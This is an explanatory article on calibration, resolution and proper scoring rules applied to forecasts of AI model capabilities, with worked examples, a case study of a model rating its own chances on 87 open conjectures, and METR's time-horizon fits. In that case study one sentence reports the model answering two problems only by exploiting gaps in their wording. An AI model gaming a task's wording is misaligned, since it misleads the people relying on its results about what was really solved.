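# Calibration and resolution in probabilistic forecasts of AI model capabilities

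## What calibration and resolution mean in a forecast of what an AI model can do

A capability forecast gives a probability that an artificial intelligence (AI) model will succeed at a task, reach a score on a test or pass some threshold of ability. Developers use such forecasts to decide which model should handle a request, and policy researchers use them to judge how soon a risky skill might arrive. Statisticians judge any probability forecast on two qualities, calibration and resolution, and a forecaster can have either one without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability come true. Resolution is the extent to which success rates differ between cases given different forecasts.

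### Three kinds of capability forecast

The narrowest kind of forecast concerns a named model and a named task. *PredictaBoard* (2025) formalizes this as an assessor that takes some features of a task and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model answers correctly. The assessor may be a separate program, a person or the model itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their own chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

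Other forecasts concern a benchmark score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 survey respondents with what happened. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, the median was 62% and the result 82%. A forecaster can turn these single numbers into probabilities by saying how likely the score is to exceed each level.

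A third kind of forecast is about when any AI model will first pass a threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% probability that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster (a person with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

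The three kinds provide very different amounts of evidence. Barkan and colleagues had 1,140 forecasts and results for each model. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three rises happened, which suggests underestimation, but three outcomes are too few to establish calibration. If the probabilities had been exactly right and the questions unrelated, all three rises would still have happened about 12% of the time.

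### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 60, so the base rate (the overall share of successes) is 60%. Before the attempts, three people each predicted the model's probability of success on every task.

The *constant forecaster* gave every task a 60% chance of being solved. The *two-level forecaster* gave 90% to each of the 50 tasks it judged easy and 30% to each of the 50 it judged hard, and the model then solved 45 of the easy tasks and 15 of the hard ones. The *overconfident ranker* gave 100% to each of the 60 tasks that the model went on to solve and 75% to each of the 40 that it failed. Every success had a higher forecast than every failure, but the average forecast was 90%, 30 points too high.

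*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast calibrated if, among the cases given any stated probability, the event happens at that rate. The constant forecaster and the two-level forecaster both pass. The overconfident ranker fails, because none of the tasks at 75% succeeded. The condition has to hold at each stated probability, not just on average. Someone who said 30% for the easy tasks and 90% for the hard ones would also average 60%, but would be badly wrong about both groups. Barkan and colleagues report overconfidence as the mean predicted success rate minus the true one, so their figure detects general optimism but misses errors that offset each other.

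A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of success on the vertical axis against the forecast probability on the horizontal axis, so calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The constant forecaster has one point, at 60% on both axes. The two-level forecaster has two points on the diagonal, at 30% and 90%. The overconfident ranker has one point in the top right corner and another at 75% across and zero up. Points below the diagonal mean that the forecasts were too high, and points above it mean that they were too low. A point based on only a few tasks can land far from the diagonal by luck, so Dimitriadis and colleagues add a histogram of the forecasts and a band that would contain 90% of the curves from a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

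The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The analyst groups similar forecasts into bins, takes the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$ and $N$ the number of all cases. The constant forecaster and the two-level forecaster both have an ECE of zero. For the overconfident ranker, 60 cases have no gap and 40 have a gap of 0.75, which gives 0.30.

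ECE is convenient, but it is hard to interpret without its binning rule. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that it can jump when forecasts barely change. Suppose the constant forecaster starts to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but only slightly, and forecasts 61% for the easy tasks and 59% for the hard ones. With ten equal bins, the two values fall on either side of the boundary at 60%, and ECE rises from zero to 0.29, although the forecasts have become more informative. With nine or eleven bins, both values share a bin and ECE is zero again. The number of bins also matters with real data. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), which predates the similarly titled paper by Dimitriadis and colleagues, plots one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and gets different diagrams.

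### Resolution and discrimination

On calibration alone, the constant forecaster and the two-level forecaster tie. Resolution separates them. It takes each group of cases that share a forecast, squares the distance between the group's success rate and the base rate, and averages over all cases:

$$\text{Resolution} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,(\text{success rate}_k - \text{base rate})^2$$

Resolution is one term of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. The constant forecaster has a single group whose success rate is the base rate, so its resolution is zero. The two-level forecaster's groups each differ from the base rate by 30 points, for a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09. The overconfident ranker's groups succeeded 100% and 0% of the time, for a resolution of 0.24, the maximum possible with a base rate of 60%. The maximum is the base rate times one minus the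 base rate, so it is never above 0.25. Real forecasters usually have resolution far below the maximum. For example, in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), the human participants' estimated resolution ranged from 0.047 to 0.068 across the conditions and phases of the experiment.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, regardless of the exact probabilities. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of successes with forecasts above a cut-off against the share of failures above it, as the cut-off falls from high to low. The area is the probability that a random success got a higher forecast than a random failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

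The example contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure. The two-level forecaster orders 1,575 of them correctly, ties on 750 and gets 75 wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 90% for easy, 30% for hard | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Overconfident ranker | 100% for successes, 75% for failures | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

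Resolution and AUROC rise together in the table, and many papers treat them as one thing. They can come apart. The perverse forecaster who says 30% for easy tasks and 90% for hard ones still splits the tasks into groups with success rates of 90% and 30%, and so has the same resolution as the two-level forecaster, 0.09. The AUROC, however, falls to 0.19, far worse than guessing. Resolution measures how much information the grouping carries, and AUROC whether the numbers run in the right direction. (Dimitriadis and colleagues use a variant of resolution, which they call a discrimination component, that requires success rates to rise with the forecast. It would give the perverse forecaster zero.)

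The base rate also changes the maximum possible resolution, but not the maximum AUROC. *PredictaBoard* notes that a perfect assessor gets an AUROC of 1 and a random one gets 0.5 whatever the share of successes, which makes AUROC useful for comparing assessors of strong and weak models. The maximum resolution is 0.0475 for a model that solves 95% of its tasks and 0.25 for a model that solves half, so a resolution of 0.04 is close to perfect for the first model and mediocre for the second.

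### Where the trade-off comes from

Calibration and resolution do not conflict in principle. Suppose a forecaster knew each task's true probability of success, given everything that anyone could observe in advance. Stating those probabilities would give full calibration over many tasks and the best attainable resolution. Any other forecast made from the same information either keeps the groups apart, which leaves resolution unchanged, or merges tasks with different true probabilities. Merging lowers resolution because the merged group's success rate is an average, which lies closer to the base rate than the extremes it replaced. If 90% and 30% are the true chances in the example, the highest expected resolution is 0.09, and nobody could match the overconfident ranker's 0.24 except by luck.

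Several studies have found better calibration and better discrimination together. In a solar-flare forecasting contest that Dimitriadis and colleagues re-examine, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts were the best of the four compared on both measures. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI models that were better at forecasting world events tended to have both lower calibration error and a higher score for telling events from non-events. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate their own answers on several scales after 38 kinds of task. Ratings of the effort a task took generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of confidence did, and they were less overoptimistic.

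Yet gains in calibration or resolution often come with losses in the other. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state to estimate the chance that its answer is right. Adding random noise to the model while training the probe generally cut ECE substantially on hard questions, but lowered AUROC in 6 of 12 settings. For one Llama model on graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.551 to 0.179 and AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.624. Such trade-offs have three main sources.

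Scarce data are the most common reason a forecaster has to give up some resolution to keep forecasts calibrated. A forecaster with 100 past results might sort them into 20 groups of five and use each group's success rate as the forecast for new tasks of that type. If the true rate is 60%, the rate in a group of five typically misses it by about 22 points through chance alone, so these forecasts will be badly calibrated on new tasks. On the old tasks, the 20 groups would show a resolution of about 0.046 even if the tasks did not differ at all. With two groups of 50, each group's rate would typically miss by about 7 points, but the forecasts would distinguish fewer types of task.

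A fitted curve can also be too simple. Many capability forecasts rest on a success curve, which gives a model's probability of success as a function of one property of the task, usually how long it takes a skilled human. Suppose half of the 100 tasks are short and half are long, with 40 of the 50 easy tasks among the short ones and the other 10 among the long. The best forecasts based on length alone are then 78% for short tasks and 42% for long ones. These forecasts are calibrated, but their resolution is 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the two-level forecaster. An analyst who stretched the curve back to 90% and 30% would make it look more decisive, but each forecast would be off by 12 percentage points and resolution would not improve, because the tasks would still be grouped the same way.

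The remaining source is the choice of which measure to reward. Anyone rewarded for low ECE alone can state the base rate every time, and *JUCAL* (2026) warns that such a forecast can reach a perfect ECE with no ability to tell cases apart. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), the constant base-rate forecast does at least as well as truthful forecasts on all the calibration measures known before that paper. In its worked example, a truthful forecaster who knows every probability has an ECE of at least 1/3, while one who always says 50% has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. Rewarding AUROC alone fails to discourage overconfidence, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so an overconfident forecaster who ranks the cases best would still get the highest score.

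### A pool of models and each model in it

All of these measures depend on which cases are included, and forecasts that are right for a pool of models can be wrong for each one. Suppose the 100 tasks are 50 attempts by a strong model, which succeeds 45 times, and 50 by a weak one, which succeeds 15 times. The constant forecast of 60% is still perfectly calibrated over the pool, but only because it is 30 points too low for the strong model and 30 points too high for the weak one, and these errors cancel. Pooling can also make a forecaster's ranking look better than it is for either model. A forecaster who says 90% for every attempt by the strong model and 30% for every attempt by the weak one has a pooled AUROC of 0.81, but an AUROC of 0.5 on each model alone, because the forecasts don't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

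A forecast that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated within groups whenever the grouping affects success. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave several models mathematics problems in ten languages. Qwen3-4B had an average success rate of 52.5%, but it solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili. Forecasting 52.5% for every problem would be calibrated across the ten languages but 38 points too high for Swahili. Separate diagrams for each group show these errors, so *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) plots predicted against observed success separately for each of 15 language models.

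## Score the forecasts and split the score into calibration and resolution

A forecaster can score well on ECE by stating the base rate every time, and AUROC doesn't penalize overconfidence. Proper scoring rules, most commonly the Brier score and the log score, avoid both problems because they give forecasters the best expected score for stating the probabilities they believe. An analyst can split either score into calibration and resolution terms to see whether a poor forecaster has the wrong probabilities or can't tell which tasks a model is more likely to solve.

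### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on a forecast $x$, between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The analyst averages the penalties over all cases, and a lower average is better. Suppose a forecaster believes a model has probability $p$ of solving a task. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $x = p$, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one.

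The plain distance between forecast and outcome looks like a reasonable penalty, but it is not proper. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying 70%, and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes the incentive to exaggerate. The expected penalty is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{expected Brier penalty} &= p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2\\ &= (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).\end{aligned}$$

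The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term is zero only at $x = p$. The same person now expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

The log score is $-\ln x$ if the model succeeds and $-\ln(1-x)$ if it fails. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the model fails a task, a forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3. A forecast of 99% gets 0.98 and 4.6, and a forecast of 100% gets 1 and infinity. A single infinite score makes the average log score infinite, however good the other forecasts are. This happened to the Korean Space Weather Agency in the solar-flare contest that Dimitriadis and colleagues re-examined in 2023, although the agency's Brier score was third best of four.

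Whether such severity is desirable depends on the use. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable. On the other hand, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%. If the event happens, the penalties are 0.998 and 0.980, compared with 6.9 and 4.6 under the log score. For a rare and dangerous capability, that tenfold difference in stated risk may be exactly what a policymaker cares about. (Both scores are for yes/no outcomes, and a forecast of a number, such as a benchmark result, needs a different rule.)

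### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The derivation starts by grouping the cases that share a forecast. Say group $k$ has $n_k$ cases, a forecast of $f_k$ and a success rate of $o_k$. The algebra that proved the Brier score proper, with $o_k$ in place of $p$, gives the group's average penalty as $(f_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaged over all groups, the second part equals the variance of all the outcomes, $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, minus the variance between groups, where $\bar{o}$ is the base rate. The result is

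$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration error here averages squared gaps, whereas ECE averages absolute gaps. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster who predicts the same cases.

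Suppose a forecaster predicts ten tasks, of which the model solves five.

| Forecast | Tasks | Solved | Success rate | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.76 |

The squared errors add up to 2.10, so the Brier score is 0.21. The three terms are:

- Calibration error: 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.01
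- Resolution: 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.05
- Uncertainty: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The three terms add up to the score: 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.21. Correcting the forecasts to 75%, 50% and 25% would lower the score only to 0.20. To do much better, the forecaster would have to get better at distinguishing the tasks the model will solve from those it won't.

A forecaster who always states the base rate has no calibration error and no resolution, so their Brier score equals the uncertainty. This score is the natural benchmark, but it changes with the base rate, which makes Brier scores from different sets of tasks hard to compare. A Brier score of 0.09 is excellent when the model solves half its tasks, but when the model solves 95% of them, it is worse than the 0.0475 from stating the base rate.

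The decomposition also shows how much calibration error can offset good resolution. The overconfident ranker from the earlier example of 100 tasks has the maximum resolution of 0.24, but a calibration error of 0.225. The resulting Brier score is 0.225, barely better than the constant forecaster's 0.24 and much worse than the two-level forecaster's 0.15. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that if two forecasters have equal Brier scores on the same set of cases, neither can be better on both calibration and resolution.

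The log score splits in the same way. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a version for any proper score, which replaces the squared gaps with that score's extra penalty for stating the wrong probability. For the ten tasks, the log score is 0.628, which is a calibration error of 0.040, minus a resolution of 0.105, plus an uncertainty of 0.693. Calibration error is 38% as large as resolution, compared with 20% under the Brier score, mainly because the log score penalizes the one failure at 90% more heavily.

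They also separate two reasons a calibrated forecast may still score badly. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, and the forecaster says 50% for all of them. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have a Brier score of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from not using the information that separates the two kinds of case, and the other 0.09 would remain even if the forecaster used it fully. Adjusting the stated probabilities after the fact can only reduce calibration error, so it removes none of the 0.16. Murphy's decomposition can't show this loss because calculating it requires an independent estimate of each case's true probability, in addition to the forecasts and outcomes.

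### When different forecasts share a bin

Murphy's formula is exact if all the forecasts in each group have the same value. But many forecasters never repeat a value, so analysts usually put similar forecasts into bins and use each bin's average. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score.

Suppose an analyst puts the 20% and 50% forecasts from the table into one bin and keeps the 90% forecasts in another. The lower bin has an average forecast of 30% and a success rate of 33%. Calibration error falls slightly, from 0.0100 to 0.0097, and resolution falls from 0.050 to 0.042. The three terms now combine to 0.218, although the Brier score of the original forecasts is still 0.210.

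*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) derives the two terms that account for the gap. One is the variance of the forecasts within each bin, which raises the score because spread that is only noise makes forecasts less accurate. The other is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within each bin, which lowers the score if the higher forecasts in a bin tend to coincide with successes. In the example, the variance term is 0.012 and the covariance term is 0.020, and 0.218 + 0.012 − 0.020 = 0.210.

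Stephenson and colleagues recommend counting both terms as part of resolution. In the example, this gives a resolution of 0.0497, much closer to the unbinned value of 0.05 than the 0.042 from the usual formula. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The true Brier score was 0.19, but the usual three-term decomposition overstated it by up to 25% when there were only a few bins. Their generalized resolution changed much less with the number of bins.

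The extra terms make the sum exact, but calibration error, like ECE, still depends on the choice of bins. With one bin it reflects only the average bias, and with many small bins it mostly reflects luck.

### Isotonic regression in place of bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues (2020) let the data determine the bins. They use isotonic regression, which estimates the success rate at each forecast value, assuming only that the rate never falls as the forecast rises. An analyst sorts the cases by forecast and writes down each outcome as 0 or 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the analyst replaces both with their average, and repeats this until the values never fall.

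Take five tasks with forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the second and third are out of order, so each becomes 0.5, and the fitted success rates are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Three Brier scores then provide the decomposition:

- The original forecasts score 0.172.
- The fitted success rates score 0.100.
- The base rate of 60%, stated for every task, scores 0.240.

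Calibration error is the gap between the first two scores, 0.072, and resolution is the gap between the last two, 0.140. Calibration error minus resolution plus the last score (0.072 − 0.140 + 0.240) exactly equals the first score, 0.172. Neither calibration error nor resolution can be negative. The method works for any proper score and needs no choice of bins. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, it estimated the true success rates more accurately than binning did at every sample size.

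If success rates rise with the forecast, as they do in the table of ten tasks, isotonic regression gives the same terms as Murphy's formula. The terms differ when success rates fall as the forecast rises. The perverse forecaster, who swapped 90% and 30%, has a Brier score of 0.51. Murphy's formula gives a calibration error of 0.36 and a resolution of 0.09, whereas isotonic regression gives 0.27 and zero. Murphy's resolution term includes information that a user could exploit by reversing the forecasts, which isotonic regression leaves out on the assumption that nobody will reverse them.

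Rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, show why it is useful to split the score. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one of the world's leading forecasting systems, but over 86 days its Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from stating the base rate. A forecast based only on past climate scored 0.234. The European system had higher resolution than the climate-based forecast (0.044 against 0.032), but it scored worse because its calibration error was three times as large (0.066 against 0.022). Someone who saw only the Brier scores might have discarded the more informative forecasts.

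Isotonic regression does not remove the problem of small samples. In the example of five tasks, it assigned a success rate of exactly 0 or 1 to three of them, which nobody should expect to hold for new tasks. Estimates of resolution from a short record are therefore still too high on average. (The fitted rates can also serve to correct later forecasts, but only if they come from separate data.)

### Forecasts with unequal weights

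Forecasters often update their probabilities while a question is open. For example, someone might make a new forecast every day for "Will any model pass this test by December?" If every daily forecast counts equally, the questions that stay open longest dominate the score. If one question is open for 10 days and another for 200, the second gets about 95% of the weight.

A four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, averaged the daily scores within each question, then averaged across questions. In the example, this gives each forecast a weight of 1/20 on the short question and 1/400 on the long one. Merkle and Hartman show that Murphy's decomposition still works if each group is weighted by the total weight of its forecasts instead of its share of the cases. Their version requires all forecasters to answer the same questions at the same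 times, so it does not directly suit a platform where people choose what to predict.

Some of their questions also had no natural "success", such as which of two candidates would win. Swapping the labels changes the base rate, and therefore both calibration and resolution, so they averaged over many ways of assigning the labels. This problem is mostly avoided when every question is about whether a model will succeed. But weighting does not add evidence, because two hundred daily forecasts about one threshold still have only one outcome.

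### Elementary scores and Murphy diagrams

A probability usually matters because someone will act on it. Suppose a developer gives a task to a model only if the forecast probability of success is above a threshold $\theta$. The developer can err by giving the model a task it fails or by withholding one it would have solved. The elementary score for that threshold assigns a penalty of $2\theta$ to a failed attempt, $2(1-\theta)$ to a missed success and zero to a correct decision. A threshold of 20% therefore suits a developer who considers a failed attempt a quarter as bad as a missed success.

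Adding up these charges over all thresholds gives the Brier score. If the model fails a task with forecast $x$, the developer wrongly assigns it at every threshold below $x$. If the model would have succeeded, the developer wrongly withholds it at every threshold above $x$. The totals are

$$\int_0^x 2\theta\,d\theta = x^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_x^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = (1-x)^2,$$

which are the two Brier penalties. Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes/no outcome is a mixture of elementary scores, and the scores differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score uses weights of $1/[2\theta(1-\theta)]$, about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%, which explains its severity towards extreme forecasts. The ordinary error rate puts all its weight on 50%. It is proper but not strictly proper, because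 it cannot distinguish a forecast of 51% from one of 99%.

A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average elementary score at each threshold, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. Ehm and colleagues proposed the diagram in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). (Some papers leave out the factor of 2, including Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, who use the diagrams to compare estimates of the length of task that models can complete.) The curves for the three forecasters of 100 tasks have these heights:

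| Forecaster | $\theta$ = 20% | $\theta$ = 50% | $\theta$ = 80% | $\theta$ = 95% | Area (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.240 |
| Two-level | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.150 |
| Overconfident ranker | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

The two-level forecaster is never worse than the constant forecaster at any threshold, so no proper score can rank the constant forecaster higher. Whether it is better than the overconfident ranker depends on the user's threshold. At a threshold of 50%, a developer using the ranker's forecasts would assign the model all 100 tasks, including the 40 that it fails. At 80%, the ranker makes no mistakes, because the failures all have forecasts of 75%. The Brier and log scores both favour the two-level forecaster, but a proper score that put enough weight on thresholds above 75% would favour the ranker.

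The standard scores can also rank forecasters differently. In the solar-flare contest, Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the Korean agency had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193 for Trinity College Dublin, but Trinity had the better log score, 0.587 against infinity. Trinity had the lower curve at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean agency had the lower one above 50%. Under the Brier score, the Korean agency was better calibrated, with an error of 0.007 against 0.034, but Trinity had the higher resolution, 0.052 against 0.035.

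Better forecasts can also tie with worse ones if the score leaves out the relevant thresholds. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) simulates an ideal forecaster, who makes the best use of the available information, and several others who distort that information or add noise. The ideal forecaster and one of the distorted ones never give a probability above 50%, so they tie on any score that uses only higher thresholds. Around a threshold of 20%, the noisy forecaster does better than two of the distorted ones.

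A user who knows how bad each kind of error would be for them should therefore look at the diagram near their own threshold. When forecasts have many users, as published forecasts of AI capabilities do, a strictly proper score such as the Brier score is a reasonable summary, and the diagram shows whether the ranking would hold for every user. To check this for a finite record, it is enough to compare the curves at the probabilities the forecasters stated.

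### A model that forecast its own success on 87 open problems

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of useful ranking with very poor calibration. On August 12, 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability of success for each. The same model family then worked on all 100 until September 1, with access to the literature and computing tools. The researchers had each claimed solution written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

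They excluded 13 problems. Eight had already been solved before the forecasts, three turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions, and the model had answered two others only by exploiting conditions missing from the wording. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
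|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every problem or the 0.103 from forecasting 0% for every problem. The forecasts were more useful as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 7% of the others.

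Most of the poor score comes from general optimism. The forecasts were 51.3 percentage points too high on average, and the square of that bias is 0.264. Subtracting it from the Brier score leaves 0.087, which is what the model would have scored if every forecast had been 51.3 points lower. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.093 (the uncertainty term), so the shifted forecasts would have done slightly better.

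This shift is only a diagnostic, because it uses the final success rate, which nobody knew in advance, and can produce impossible probabilities. For example, a forecast of 50% would become −1.3%. Raising negative values to zero would lower the Brier score slightly more, but it would make the log score infinite, because the model solved one of the problems forecast at 50%.

Murphy's decomposition over the five bands gives a similar result. Calibration error is about 0.267, resolution 0.010 and uncertainty 0.093, which combine to give the reported score to within about 0.001. The resolution is 11% of the maximum for this base rate, and forecasts containing no information would still show a resolution of about 0.004 on average with five bands. The ranking could therefore improve the probabilities less than its AUROC of 0.714 suggests, because successes are so rare that even a good ranking leaves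 most high-ranked problems unsolved.

The ranking is uncertain. Five of the nine solutions came from two clusters of related problems, so the study contains fewer than nine independent successes. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related problems, using 92 problems rather than 87. The 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. The AUROC was 0.730 among the 46 lesser-known problems in that set, which had eight successes, and 0.167 among the 46 better-known ones, though the second figure is based on a single success.

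The overconfidence is much harder to attribute to chance, since the success rate was below the average forecast in every band. But it may not generalize. The study covers one model and one branch of mathematics, and the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. This selection tends to favour problems whose chances of success the model overestimated, and it leaves no evidence about lower forecasts. Some of the Lean proofs also assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

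The researchers also did not define the forecast event precisely. They asked about success in one or two focused sessions, but the work lasted almost three weeks, and they do not report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it thought promising, its forecasts would have helped cause the successes they appeared to predict.

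## Fit a success curve to one model or to many

ChatGPT stated its own chances of settling each conjecture, but an analyst can also estimate a model's chances from its record on other tasks. Analysts usually do this with a success curve, which relates the model's chance of success to how long a task takes a skilled human. The best-known curves come from METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI models complete tasks on their own. METR's method makes each model's forecasts right on average over the tasks used in the fit. The slope of the curve is much less reliable, and forecasts for very short and very long tasks depend heavily on it.

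### METR's fit, step by step

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR now uses 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take more than 20 hours. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes.

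For most tasks, METR times skilled professionals and takes the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacks usable timings for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those. Kwa and colleagues had each model attempt each task about eight times, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now gives the number as six. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, using a pass mark based on human performance if the task has a continuous score.

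The curve for each model is

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ and $\beta$ are numbers that METR estimates from the model's results. At $t = h$ the probability is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are $(h/t)^\beta$, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds by $2^{-\beta}$.

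Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success probability $q$:

$$q\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad 80\%\text{ horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore $4^{-1/\beta}$, which depends only on the slope $\beta$. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses this ratio as a quick check on whether a slope is above or below 1.

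In March 2026, METR's fit gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. One horizon is about ten times the other, so the slope is about 0.6. With $h$ rounded to 12 hours, or 720 minutes, the curve gives these forecasts:

- For a 1-minute task, the odds are $720^{0.6} \approx 52$, so the probability of success is 98%.
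- For a 4-hour task, the odds are $3^{0.6} \approx 1.93$, so the probability is 66%.
- For a 48-hour task, the odds are $0.25^{0.6} \approx 0.44$, so the probability is 30%.

The last figure is an extrapolation, since none of METR's tasks takes a human more than 30 hours.

### What the fitting equations guarantee

METR chooses the level and slope of each model's curve to maximize the weighted log-likelihood,

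$$\sum_i w_i\bigl[S_i \log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

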